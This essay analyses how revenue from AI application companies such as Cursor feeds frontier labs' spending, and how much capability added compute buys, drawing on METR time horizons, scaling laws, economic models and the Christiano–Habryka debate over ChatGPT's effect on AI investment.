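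Most of the reviewed methods had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Those that required extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from other researchers' published results on particular tasks, so they do not mean that a search tool makes a model five times better at everything.

In Cursor's more recent tests of Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's software, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the same model in its own setup. That difference of 7.9 points is almost as large as the 8.6 points that Cursor's training of Composer 2 added to Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's software.

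OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's software and 77.3 in OpenAI's own report. Cursor counted three of the 89 tasks as failures because safety filters blocked them, but this explains at most 3.4 points of the gap. Developers report results from setups that suit their models, although GLM-5 did slightly better in Cursor's software than in its developer's own test.

Software can also make a given result cheaper. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared Cursor's old and new systems for coordinating many agents as they built SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The new system produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Giving a model more time can also improve its results. On a test of exploiting software flaws, each doubling of SWE-2.1's working time added about the same number of percentage points to its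 success rate.

Companies later train some of these methods into their models. When a long task reaches the limit of how much text a model can handle at once, many products ask the model to summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. Cursor included these summaries in Composer's training and rewarded the ones that led to successful results. Composer then made fewer errors and used fewer tokens than it did with a separate summarising instruction.

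### Competition for staff

Application companies also hire engineers who might otherwise have worked on frontier models, so they could slow capabilities research even while funding it. Only a small number of people at these companies seem to train models. The report on SWE-1.7 has 17 authors. Even if each cost Cognition $2 million a year, the total would be $34 million, about half of one percent of what Anthropic now spends on staff. However, salaries elsewhere suggest real competition for engineers. TechCrunch reported that Mechanize, a small supplier of environments, was offering software engineers $500,000 a year.

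A few exceptional researchers could matter more than these averages suggest, but they may not stay at application companies. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, according to Reuters, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Two leaders of Claude Code left Anthropic for Cursor that month and returned within about two weeks. Cursor's researchers now help train Grok.

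Researchers who stay at application companies still contribute to the field. Cursor has published its training methods and some of its low-level code for efficient training, which any frontier developer can use. The larger loss to frontier research may be the engineers who build products and never train a model. Their tools partly offset this loss, since researchers at frontier developers use coding assistants too. Anthropic also spends far more on computing than on staff, so losing some engineers to application companies probably slows it less than losing the revenue from those companies would.

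## How much capability additional spending buys

A developer that permanently raised its spending on research and training compute by 10% would probably reach each new level of capability one to four weeks sooner. Researchers know fairly well how much computing power the extra money would buy, but much less about how far that computing power would improve capability. Models have improved faster since 2024, although the compute used to train them seems to have kept growing at its old rate.

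### From spending to computing power

The largest training runs use more compute each year because developers spend more on them and because each dollar buys more computing:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

If a developer spends twice as much on a run as it did a year ago, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, the new run uses three times as much compute.

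Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives rates for both factors. The cost of training frontier models has grown about 3.5 times a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023:

3.5 × 1.49 = about 5.2

This fits Epoch's separate estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Most of that growth has come from higher spending. If budgets had stayed flat, better chips would have raised training compute by about 50% a year.

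Older estimates of growth in cost and compute are less consistent with each other. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models released by the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. It calculated the cost of each final training run as the electricity used plus the value the hardware lost during the run. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, or about 3 without the models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices the paper had to estimate. The paper assumed that computing per dollar improved by a factor of 1.38 a year. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.38 implies that compute grew by a factor of only 3.3 a year, well below the measured growth. Part of the gap probably arises because the 1.38 covers arithmetic at one fixed precision, while developers have also gained speed by switching to less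 precise numbers.

Training compute kept growing until at least the middle of 2025. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released 19 months later, took about 5 × 10²⁶, which implies growth of 4.3 times a year. By the same arithmetic as for Cursor's Composer 2.5, training Grok 4 would have cost about $870 million at rental prices. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give about twice the cost that their main method does. By that method, Grok 4 would have cost perhaps $430 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4 two years earlier. Their trend pointed to a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027, but the first may well have come sooner.

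"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, including experiments and failures. That range now looks low, since more recent work on OpenAI implies a factor of about ten. The paper also estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models it examined most closely, which included GPT-3 and GPT-4. But Anthropic now spends almost six times as much on computing as on staff.

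The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they therefore need about double the share of the world's chips each year, unless they also last longer. Developers can temporarily divert chips from other uses. In one forecast that Kumar and Manning use, total AI computing grows 3.4 times a year: 1.35 times from more chips, 1.65 times from better ones, and 1.5 times from using a larger share of them for AI.

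### Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

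METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks. The first three rows below come from the January update, and the last from November.

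| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (METR's "7 months") | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 measurement | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Progress on these tasks did speed up, but the size of the speed-up depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also partly guesswork, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

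*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The trend is a better guide than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

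However, the same proportional increase in time horizon is easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through this easier range between 2024 and early 2025, from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This probably exaggerates the trend since 2024.

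Work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A developer that pays for a longer horizon on METR's tasks may therefore gain much less on its own work.

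### Diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the compute used to train it, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated one for time horizons:

time horizon = *k* × *C*^0.454

Here *C* is training compute, and *k* depends on the quality of the training methods. The analysis held the methods constant by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute, a single exponent of 0.454 explained about 95% of the variation within the families.

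An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. Suppose a $100 million training run produces a model with a 10-hour horizon, and the developer then increases the budget without changing its methods.

| Cost of training run | Time horizon | Hours gained per extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10.0 hours | – |
| $200 million | 13.7 hours | 3.7 |
| $400 million | 18.8 hours | 2.5 |
| $800 million | 25.7 hours | 1.7 |

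Each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by 37% and costs twice as much as the previous one. To double the horizon through compute alone, the developer would have to multiply its budget by 4.6.

Returns may diminish faster than the formula predicts. The largest models in the two families did slightly worse than predicted, and all the models in both families were much weaker than today's, so the exponent may not hold for tasks that take people days or weeks.

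Developers can also buy capability after training by letting a model work longer on each request. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI development, a tenfold increase in training compute has the same effect as a 10- to 100-fold increase in inference compute, but only up to a limit. Tasks beyond that limit are too hard for the AI model however long it works, and only more training helps.

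### Why better methods also need computing power

In practice, developers also improve their methods. Studies that *GATE* draws on found that the compute needed to reach a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each year's improvement in methods is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

These improvements seem free, but researchers have to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the tests themselves take a lot of computing. Whitfill and colleagues describe the process with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

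d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the efficiency of the methods and *E* is the compute available for experiments. *λ* determines how much additional experiments speed up progress, and *β* determines how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. If *E* stays the same, *A* keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. A developer needs steadily growing research compute to keep improving its methods by the same percentage each year.

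Combining this equation with the scaling law gives a simple result:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research and training compute

On a logarithmic scale, twofold annual growth is half the rate of fourfold growth. If a developer's compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so *c* is about 1. A developer that permanently adds 10% to its research and training compute should therefore eventually lengthen its horizon by about 10%. It gets the first 4.4% as soon as it trains a larger model, and the rest comes later from better methods. The initial 4.4% is worth about a week of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, and the full 10% is worth about four weeks if they double every seven months.

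Anthropic may have kept about $220 million of Cursor's payments in 2025, equal to about 5% of its estimated spending on research compute that year. Spending all of it on research compute would have brought Anthropic's progress forward by 5 to 10 days, at the doubling time of 131 days. This estimate excludes any money the revenue helped Anthropic raise from investors.

### A forecast of slower growth

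In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They used OpenAI's projections of its computing costs up to 2030, which The Information had reported. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for 2029–2030, and that computing per dollar would keep improving as before.

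| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns diminish faster | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. If the growth rate halved, each doubling would take 14 months instead of seven. A milestone four doublings away would then take 56 months to reach instead of 28, a delay of 28 months. A milestone eight doublings away would be delayed by 56 months.

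The most disputed assumption is that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits the search for better methods. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But the assumption also rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips, so the forecast applies only as long as that does not happen.

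The forecast also started from a doubling time of seven months, almost twice the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured a year later. If the newer pace continued, models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work, about 167 hours, by around September 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown would not have begun by then, so the four-year delay to this milestone would disappear. The slowdown would still delay longer tasks, but halving the growth rate would add 3.6 months to each remaining doubling instead of seven.

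The faster pace casts doubt on the model itself as well as on the dates it predicts. Whitfill and colleagues based their result on steady growth in both compute and time horizons. Growth in time horizons has since sped up, with no sign of a similar change in training compute. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in its own index, which combines many tests. The first reasoning models, which learn mostly through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. After that, the best scores rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

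Some of this may be a one-off gain. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of compute. The November 2026 measurement still shows growth of 10 times a year, so no slowdown has appeared yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress in other kinds of work may have followed the old relationship with compute more closely.

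### When the whole industry buys at once

So far the arithmetic has assumed that twice the money buys twice the computing power. That is roughly true for one small buyer. In *GATE*, however, the unit cost rises when the whole world tries to expand its computing power quickly, because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and start up and depends on specialised equipment. To get hardware that would normally cost *I*, buyers together have to pay:

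total cost = *Q* ÷ (*χaH*) × [(1 + *aHI* ÷ *Q*)^*χ* − 1]

*Q* is the existing stock of computing power and *H* is the amount a dollar buys at normal prices, so *HI* ÷ *Q* is the proportion by which a year's purchases increase that stock. The parameter *a* sets how sensitive costs are to rapid growth, and *χ* sets how steeply they rise. Epoch considers values of *χ* above 2.

The table uses *a* = 0.5 and *χ* = 3, which are values chosen for illustration.

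| Addition to the world's stock in a year | Average cost (normal = 1) | Cost of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.25 |
| 150% | 1.94 | 3.06 |

With these values, the industry would pay 84% more for 50% more hardware if it added 150% instead of 100%. Money that reaches every developer at once, as in a boom in applications, therefore buys less computing than any one developer would expect from current prices. Some of the money ends up as higher profits for chip makers and cloud companies.

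Recent prices give the idea mixed support. The high price of Anthropic's short-term computing in 2026 fits it, but across the industry, chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023 despite heavy purchases. After demand surged, performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *GATE* allows for prices to fall in some years, because better chips can outweigh the cost of hurried expansion. The size of the effect is uncertain because we can't observe how much further prices would have fallen with slower growth.

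### Cheap improvements and AI researchers

Some methods improve a finished model for less than 1% of its original training cost. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger initial runs still help. The best open models that fit on a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A developer that ran short of money could keep using low-cost methods, many of them discovered with other companies' research budgets. It would probably fall months behind the frontier, but its models would continue to improve.

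AI systems that do research could have a much larger effect on how much capability money buys. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

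The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further.

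Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Faster researchers want to run more experiments, so Anthropic had good reason to increase its research compute along with its use of AI. He uses a model in which both matter:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour through AI assistance makes progress 1.46 times as fast if nothing else changes, and twice as fast if research compute also doubles. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is taken into account. Anthropic probably spent at least three times as much on research compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in an average quarter of 2025. But its compute had been growing about that fast for years, so it is unclear how much of the increase was a response to AI assistance.

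In the same model, additional spending speeds up progress more as AI takes over research work. If a developer doubles its research compute but keeps the same number of human researchers, progress becomes about 37% faster. If AI systems do nearly all the research, doubling the chips doubles both compute and labour, and progress becomes twice as fast.

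## How far demand for applications caused the rise in capabilities funding

If applications had sold poorly, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have had most of the money they spent in 2026. Customers covered about 69% of the two companies' spending in the third quarter, and investors valued the companies largely on their sales. Poor sales would have had much less effect on the first big rise in spending, in 2023, because applications had earned very little by then. The companies buying chips were acting on expected sales and on fear of their rivals.

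### Two investments that depend on each other

A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, keeps improving and has uses in many industries. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled how such a technology develops. In their model, a company that makes the core technology decides how much to improve it, and companies in each industry decide how much to invest in applications. Each kind of investment raises the return on the other. For example, a better language model makes a coding assistant more worth building, and a better coding assistant brings in more buyers for the next model.

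Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer invests 10 plus half of whatever application companies invest, and that application companies invest 10 plus half of whatever the developer invests. Each side then invests 20. If weak demand makes application companies invest 6 less at any given quality of model, the developer responds by investing 3 less, application companies then cut another 1.5, and so on, until the developer invests 16 and application companies invest 12, a combined fall of 12 from an initial cut of 6.

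In this example, the developer would still invest 10 if there were no applications, and it adds 50 cents for every dollar that application companies invest. Disagreements about how much applications have contributed to AI funding are mostly about these two numbers, and nobody has measured either.

Model developers and application companies also both invest less than would be best for them jointly. For example, a developer could spend $100 million on an improvement that would add $150 million to the profits of the whole chain. If it received only 40% of that gain, it would get back $60 million, so it wouldn't make the improvement. Application companies have the same problem, because part of what their products earn goes to the developer. Industries also benefit from one another's purchases without paying one another. When a developer builds a better model because of demand from coding companies,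 hospitals and law firms can use it too.

A merger partly solves this problem. SpaceX now receives the whole gain when a better model makes Cursor more valuable, so it has more reason than an outside supplier to pay for one.

### Bargaining before investing

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, asked how a model developer and a company that adapts its model, which they call a specialist, might divide the revenue. Their game has three steps. The two companies agree on the developer's share, *δ*. The developer then invests in the model, and finally the specialist invests in improving it for its own industry. In the simplest version, revenue equals the performance of the finished product, and the cost of an improvement rises with its square:

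performance of the model = *δ* ÷ 2*c*₀

improvement by the specialist = (1 − *δ*) ÷ 2*c*₁

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive improvements are for the developer and the specialist. Each company invests until the next small improvement would cost as much as the company's share of the extra revenue. The table uses the illustrative values *c*₀ = 0.01 and *c*₁ = 0.005, so an improvement of a given size costs the specialist half what it costs the developer.

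| Developer's share | Developer's spending | Total revenue | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| 67% | 11.1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 75.0 | 31.3 | 25.0 |

A developer powerful enough to dictate terms would take two thirds of the revenue and leave the rest to the specialist, to give it a reason to improve the product. Laufer and colleagues compare this with Apple, which lets outside companies build iPhone apps and takes a share of the proceeds. But if the specialist's improvements cost at least as much as the developer's, a dominant developer does best by taking all the revenue. Anthropic may have come to see coding assistants roughly this way, and it turned out to be good at building them itself.

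The developer's spending on the model falls quickly as its share of revenue falls. At a 50% share, it spends a quarter of what it would if it kept all the revenue. Generous terms for application companies can therefore lead to better products but less research on the underlying model.

With many specialists, the developer collects a share from each. Laufer and colleagues sort specialists into contributors, which invest in improving the model, free-riders, which sell it as it is, and abstainers, which make no deal. Free-riders still pay the developer, so only abstainers deprive it of income. Assuming the same kind of costs, the developer's spending falls by 19% if one of ten equal specialists abstains and by 75% if half of them do.

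These falls are too steep to apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the developer in the game has no other reason to invest. The simplest version also leaves out the feedback in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, since the specialist's improvements cost the same however good the developer's model already is. Both companies in the game also keep to their agreement, whereas Anthropic raised the price of caching after Cursor had built its product around Claude. A company that expects its supplier to change the terms later will invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem.

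### What ChatGPT was worth

An early attempt to quantify these effects took place in the comments on a blog post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). In the post, published in late January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended his earlier research at OpenAI. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF made language models easier to sell and so hastened artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

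Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone led to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this estimate was unreasonable. He argued that ChatGPT succeeded mainly by putting a model that was already better than most people realised behind a simple chat window, and that people would have found out how good it was anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also pointed to many other possible causes of AI investment, including GPT-3, Microsoft's support for OpenAI and OpenAI's existence, and objected that if each were credited the way Habryka credited ChatGPT, the estimates would add up to far more than the total investment.

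That objection is weaker than it looks, because the effects of separate causes need not add up to the total. One commenter pointed out that if a company would never have existed without both of its founders, each is responsible for all of it, and their contributions add up to 200%. Independent causes can also partly cancel out. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically move the total by only $100 billion.

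Habryka then showed how he might reach $10 billion:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion.
- It could vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation would depend on how well products did. That is $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT would account for 8% to 20% of this product-dependent part, or $10 billion.

Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. With such a large total, he was willing to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, compared with Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks.

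Most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates comes from how much they thought each dollar invested would speed up AGI. Habryka had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He thought an unusually large part of ChatGPT's $10 billion would go to AGI research, so he gave that money three to five times the weight of other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that weight gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and from the further investment he expected the $10 billion to attract.

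The extra weight given to investment attributed to ChatGPT is a strong assumption. If a tenth of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research, and a dollar spent elsewhere is worth a tenth of a research dollar, the average dollar is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of a research dollar. For the investment attributed to ChatGPT to be worth three to five times as much per dollar, between 52% and 94% of it would have to go to AGI research. The money Google moved into its own laboratories might reach that share, but money for startups selling chatbots would not.

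Total investment matters almost as much. One commenter thought Habryka's figure was inflated and guessed that the major technology companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 20%. At Christiano's rate of about half a week for each percentage point, that increase would correspond to 8 to 10 weeks, which is within Habryka's range.

All these numbers were guesses made before OpenAI released GPT-4. Habryka said he had "randomly guessed" his factor of ten, and Christiano wrote that he had not thought much about his estimate. The factor of ten has proved fairly accurate. Model developers have probably received 10 to 50 cents of each dollar that customers spend on applications, and only part of that pays for research. For coding companies, which spend most of their revenue on models, a tenth was probably too low.

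### The jump in chip sales

The first good evidence came a few months later, in May, when Nvidia (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $4.28 billion for the quarter to April and forecast total revenue of $11 billion for the next one. Analysts had expected $7.17 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia data center revenue, outlook strong due to AI infrastructure boom*. Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock at a Glance* then predicted data-centre revenue of $7.6 billion, but Nvidia reported $10.32 billion in August. Nvidia (2024) reported $18.4 billion for the quarter to January. The October 2023 figure in the table is calculated from the growth rate in that report.

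| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Above the April 2023 level |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | – |
| July 2023 | $10.3 billion | $6.0 billion |
| October 2023 | $14.5 billion | $10.2 billion |
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | $14.1 billion |

In nine months, customers spent about $30 billion more than they would have at April's rate. Habryka's estimate of $10 billion therefore looks low for the effect of language models in general on investment. It could still be right for ChatGPT alone, because buyers had also seen GPT-4 by then, and many of them would have wanted Nvidia's new chip, the H100, anyway.

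Christiano's point about timing also limits how large the effect could have been. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks at most. It would have brought AGI forward by less than that, because research was already under way and did not depend entirely on the boom. On that assumption, Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks is too high, but his lower estimate of 8 weeks could still be right. However, GPT-4 might have made a smaller impression without ChatGPT, which gave the public an easy way to try it.

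Application sales cannot have paid for these chips, which companies bought because they expected a market for applications to appear. At the start of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre sales were running at about $74 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $2.1 billion.

The largest cloud companies also did not increase their budgets at first. Their capital expenditure was $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. They seem to have bought more AI chips by spending less on other things. In August 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised companies to "divert their capital budget" to AI computing, as quoted in GovCon Wire's *NVIDIA Logs Record Q2 Fiscal 2024 Revenue Growth*.

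Budgets rose steeply afterwards, to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which includes finance leases, puts 2025 at nearly $500 billion and growth since GPT-4 at 70% a year. Estimates of how much of this would have happened without language models depend on assumptions about the years before. The table compares Vanguard's figure for 2025 with three possible trends.

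| Growth without language models | Capex in 2025 | Actual spending above this |
|---|---|---|
| None after 2023 | $154 billion | $262 billion |
| 10% a year after 2023 | $186 billion | $230 billion |
| 28% a year after 2022, as in 2020–2022 | $334 billion | $82 billion |

The last row probably overstates the old trend, since demand for online services boomed during the pandemic. But hyperscalers were already increasing their spending quickly before ChatGPT, so it would be a mistake to attribute all the growth since then to AI.

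### Whether revenue came before capital

In 2024, investors put about $29.5 billion into developers of foundation models, according to S&P Global. That was 14 times the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of the year, so the capital clearly came before the revenue.

Revenue has since come to cover a larger share of costs. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $43.7 billion and took in $17.6 billion in revenue, or 40% of what they spent. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion and took in $10 billion, while Anthropic spent about $14.4 billion and took in more than that. Leaving out Anthropic's surplus, revenue covered about $24.4 billion of the combined $35.3 billion in costs, or 69%. The cost figures exclude share-based pay at Anthropic and perhaps other costs at both companies.

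If those customers had never appeared, the developers would not have needed all of that money, because much of it paid for serving them. The better test is how much investors would have supplied. Anthropic had run-rate revenue of about $5 billion in August 2025, and investors soon afterwards valued it at 37 times that amount. Suppose its revenue had stayed there until May 2026, and investors had kept paying the same multiple:

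$5 billion × 37 × 6.7% = about $12 billion

If Anthropic's sales had not grown and investors had still valued it at 37 times its revenue, it would have raised $12 billion in the May round by selling the same share of itself, instead of $65 billion. Growth in sales therefore accounts for about four fifths of the round. The true proportion is probably higher, because a company whose revenue had stopped growing would not have kept that multiple.

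The order of events in 2024 is consistent with applications being important then, because investors were buying shares in expectation of future sales. They would have stopped buying if the sales had not come, though funding would have fallen only after a delay of perhaps one or two years. Epoch AI credits revenue and funding together with allowing OpenAI and Anthropic to add computing power faster than the rest of the world, and the two are hard to separate after 2024.

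### Money that did not depend on application sales

Some developers had reasons to spend besides demand for applications, and could pay without revenue from AI products. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so weak sales of AI products would not have forced them to stop spending. American companies in general also had unusually large cash reserves. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held cash equal to 3.3 times their annual capital expenditure, and they have since used some of it to pay for data centres, according to S&P Global (2026).

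Rivalry is the motive executives state most openly. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the "risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as quoted by Silicon Canals. Executives at competing companies who believe this will keep building even when current sales don't justify it. Silicon Canals also cites an estimate by CreditSights, a credit research firm, that AI would account for about 75% of hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026.

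Dubach estimates in *AI Capex Arms Race*, a post on a personal blog, that sales directly attributable to AI covered only about 15% of AI capex. The figure is rough and relies on an estimate of annual revenue, $50 billion to $100 billion, that is already out of date. It also compares one year's sales with the cost of buildings and chips that will earn money for several years. But even a ratio twice as high would mean that hyperscalers were spending mainly in expectation of future sales.

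Belief in AGI has also attracted investment. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others announced the Stargate project to support the development of AGI, with plans to put $100 billion into data centres immediately and $500 billion over time, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Elon Musk claimed they didn't have the money. A clearer example is Safe Superintelligence, which raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its founders set it up to build superintelligence without selling other products along the way, so its investors can't have been counting on near-term revenue from applications.

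However, the source of the money does not establish why it was spent. Google could pay for its models from advertising, but if Habryka was right about the race, it spent as much as it did because an application, ChatGPT, had become popular. ChatGPT also threatened the search business that brought in the advertising. If chatbots had been unpopular, Google would still have had the money but much less reason to hurry. The rivalry that now seems independent of application sales is therefore probably due in good part to ChatGPT.

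If applications had sold poorly, developers without another business, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have suffered most. A few investors would have continued to bet on AGI, and the two companies could have raised billions of dollars from them, but probably not tens of billions every year. Google and Meta might have kept up steady research, as Google did for years before ChatGPT.

### Whether applications take money from models

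Some investment in applications may have replaced investment in research. An investor who puts a dollar into a coding company can't also put that dollar into Anthropic. If the company spends half of it on Anthropic's tokens and Anthropic has a gross margin of 40%, Anthropic makes 20 cents in gross profit. The investment then reduces funding for models if model developers would otherwise have received more than 20 cents of the dollar.

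That threshold is too low because it leaves out the effect on share prices. If the coding company's purchases add 50 cents to Anthropic's annual revenue, Anthropic could raise about 69 cents more at the ratios of its May 2026 funding round, which lifts the threshold to 89 cents. Investors in young application companies would rarely have put that much of each dollar into model developers instead. Much of the money comes from funds that specialise in small early rounds and could not have bought a useful stake in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

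Application companies also raised fairly little compared with model developers. If investors had given model developers everything that application companies raised in 2025, the developers would have received 13% to 34% more. Anthropic still has most of what it raised in the bank, so more funding would not have let it spend faster.

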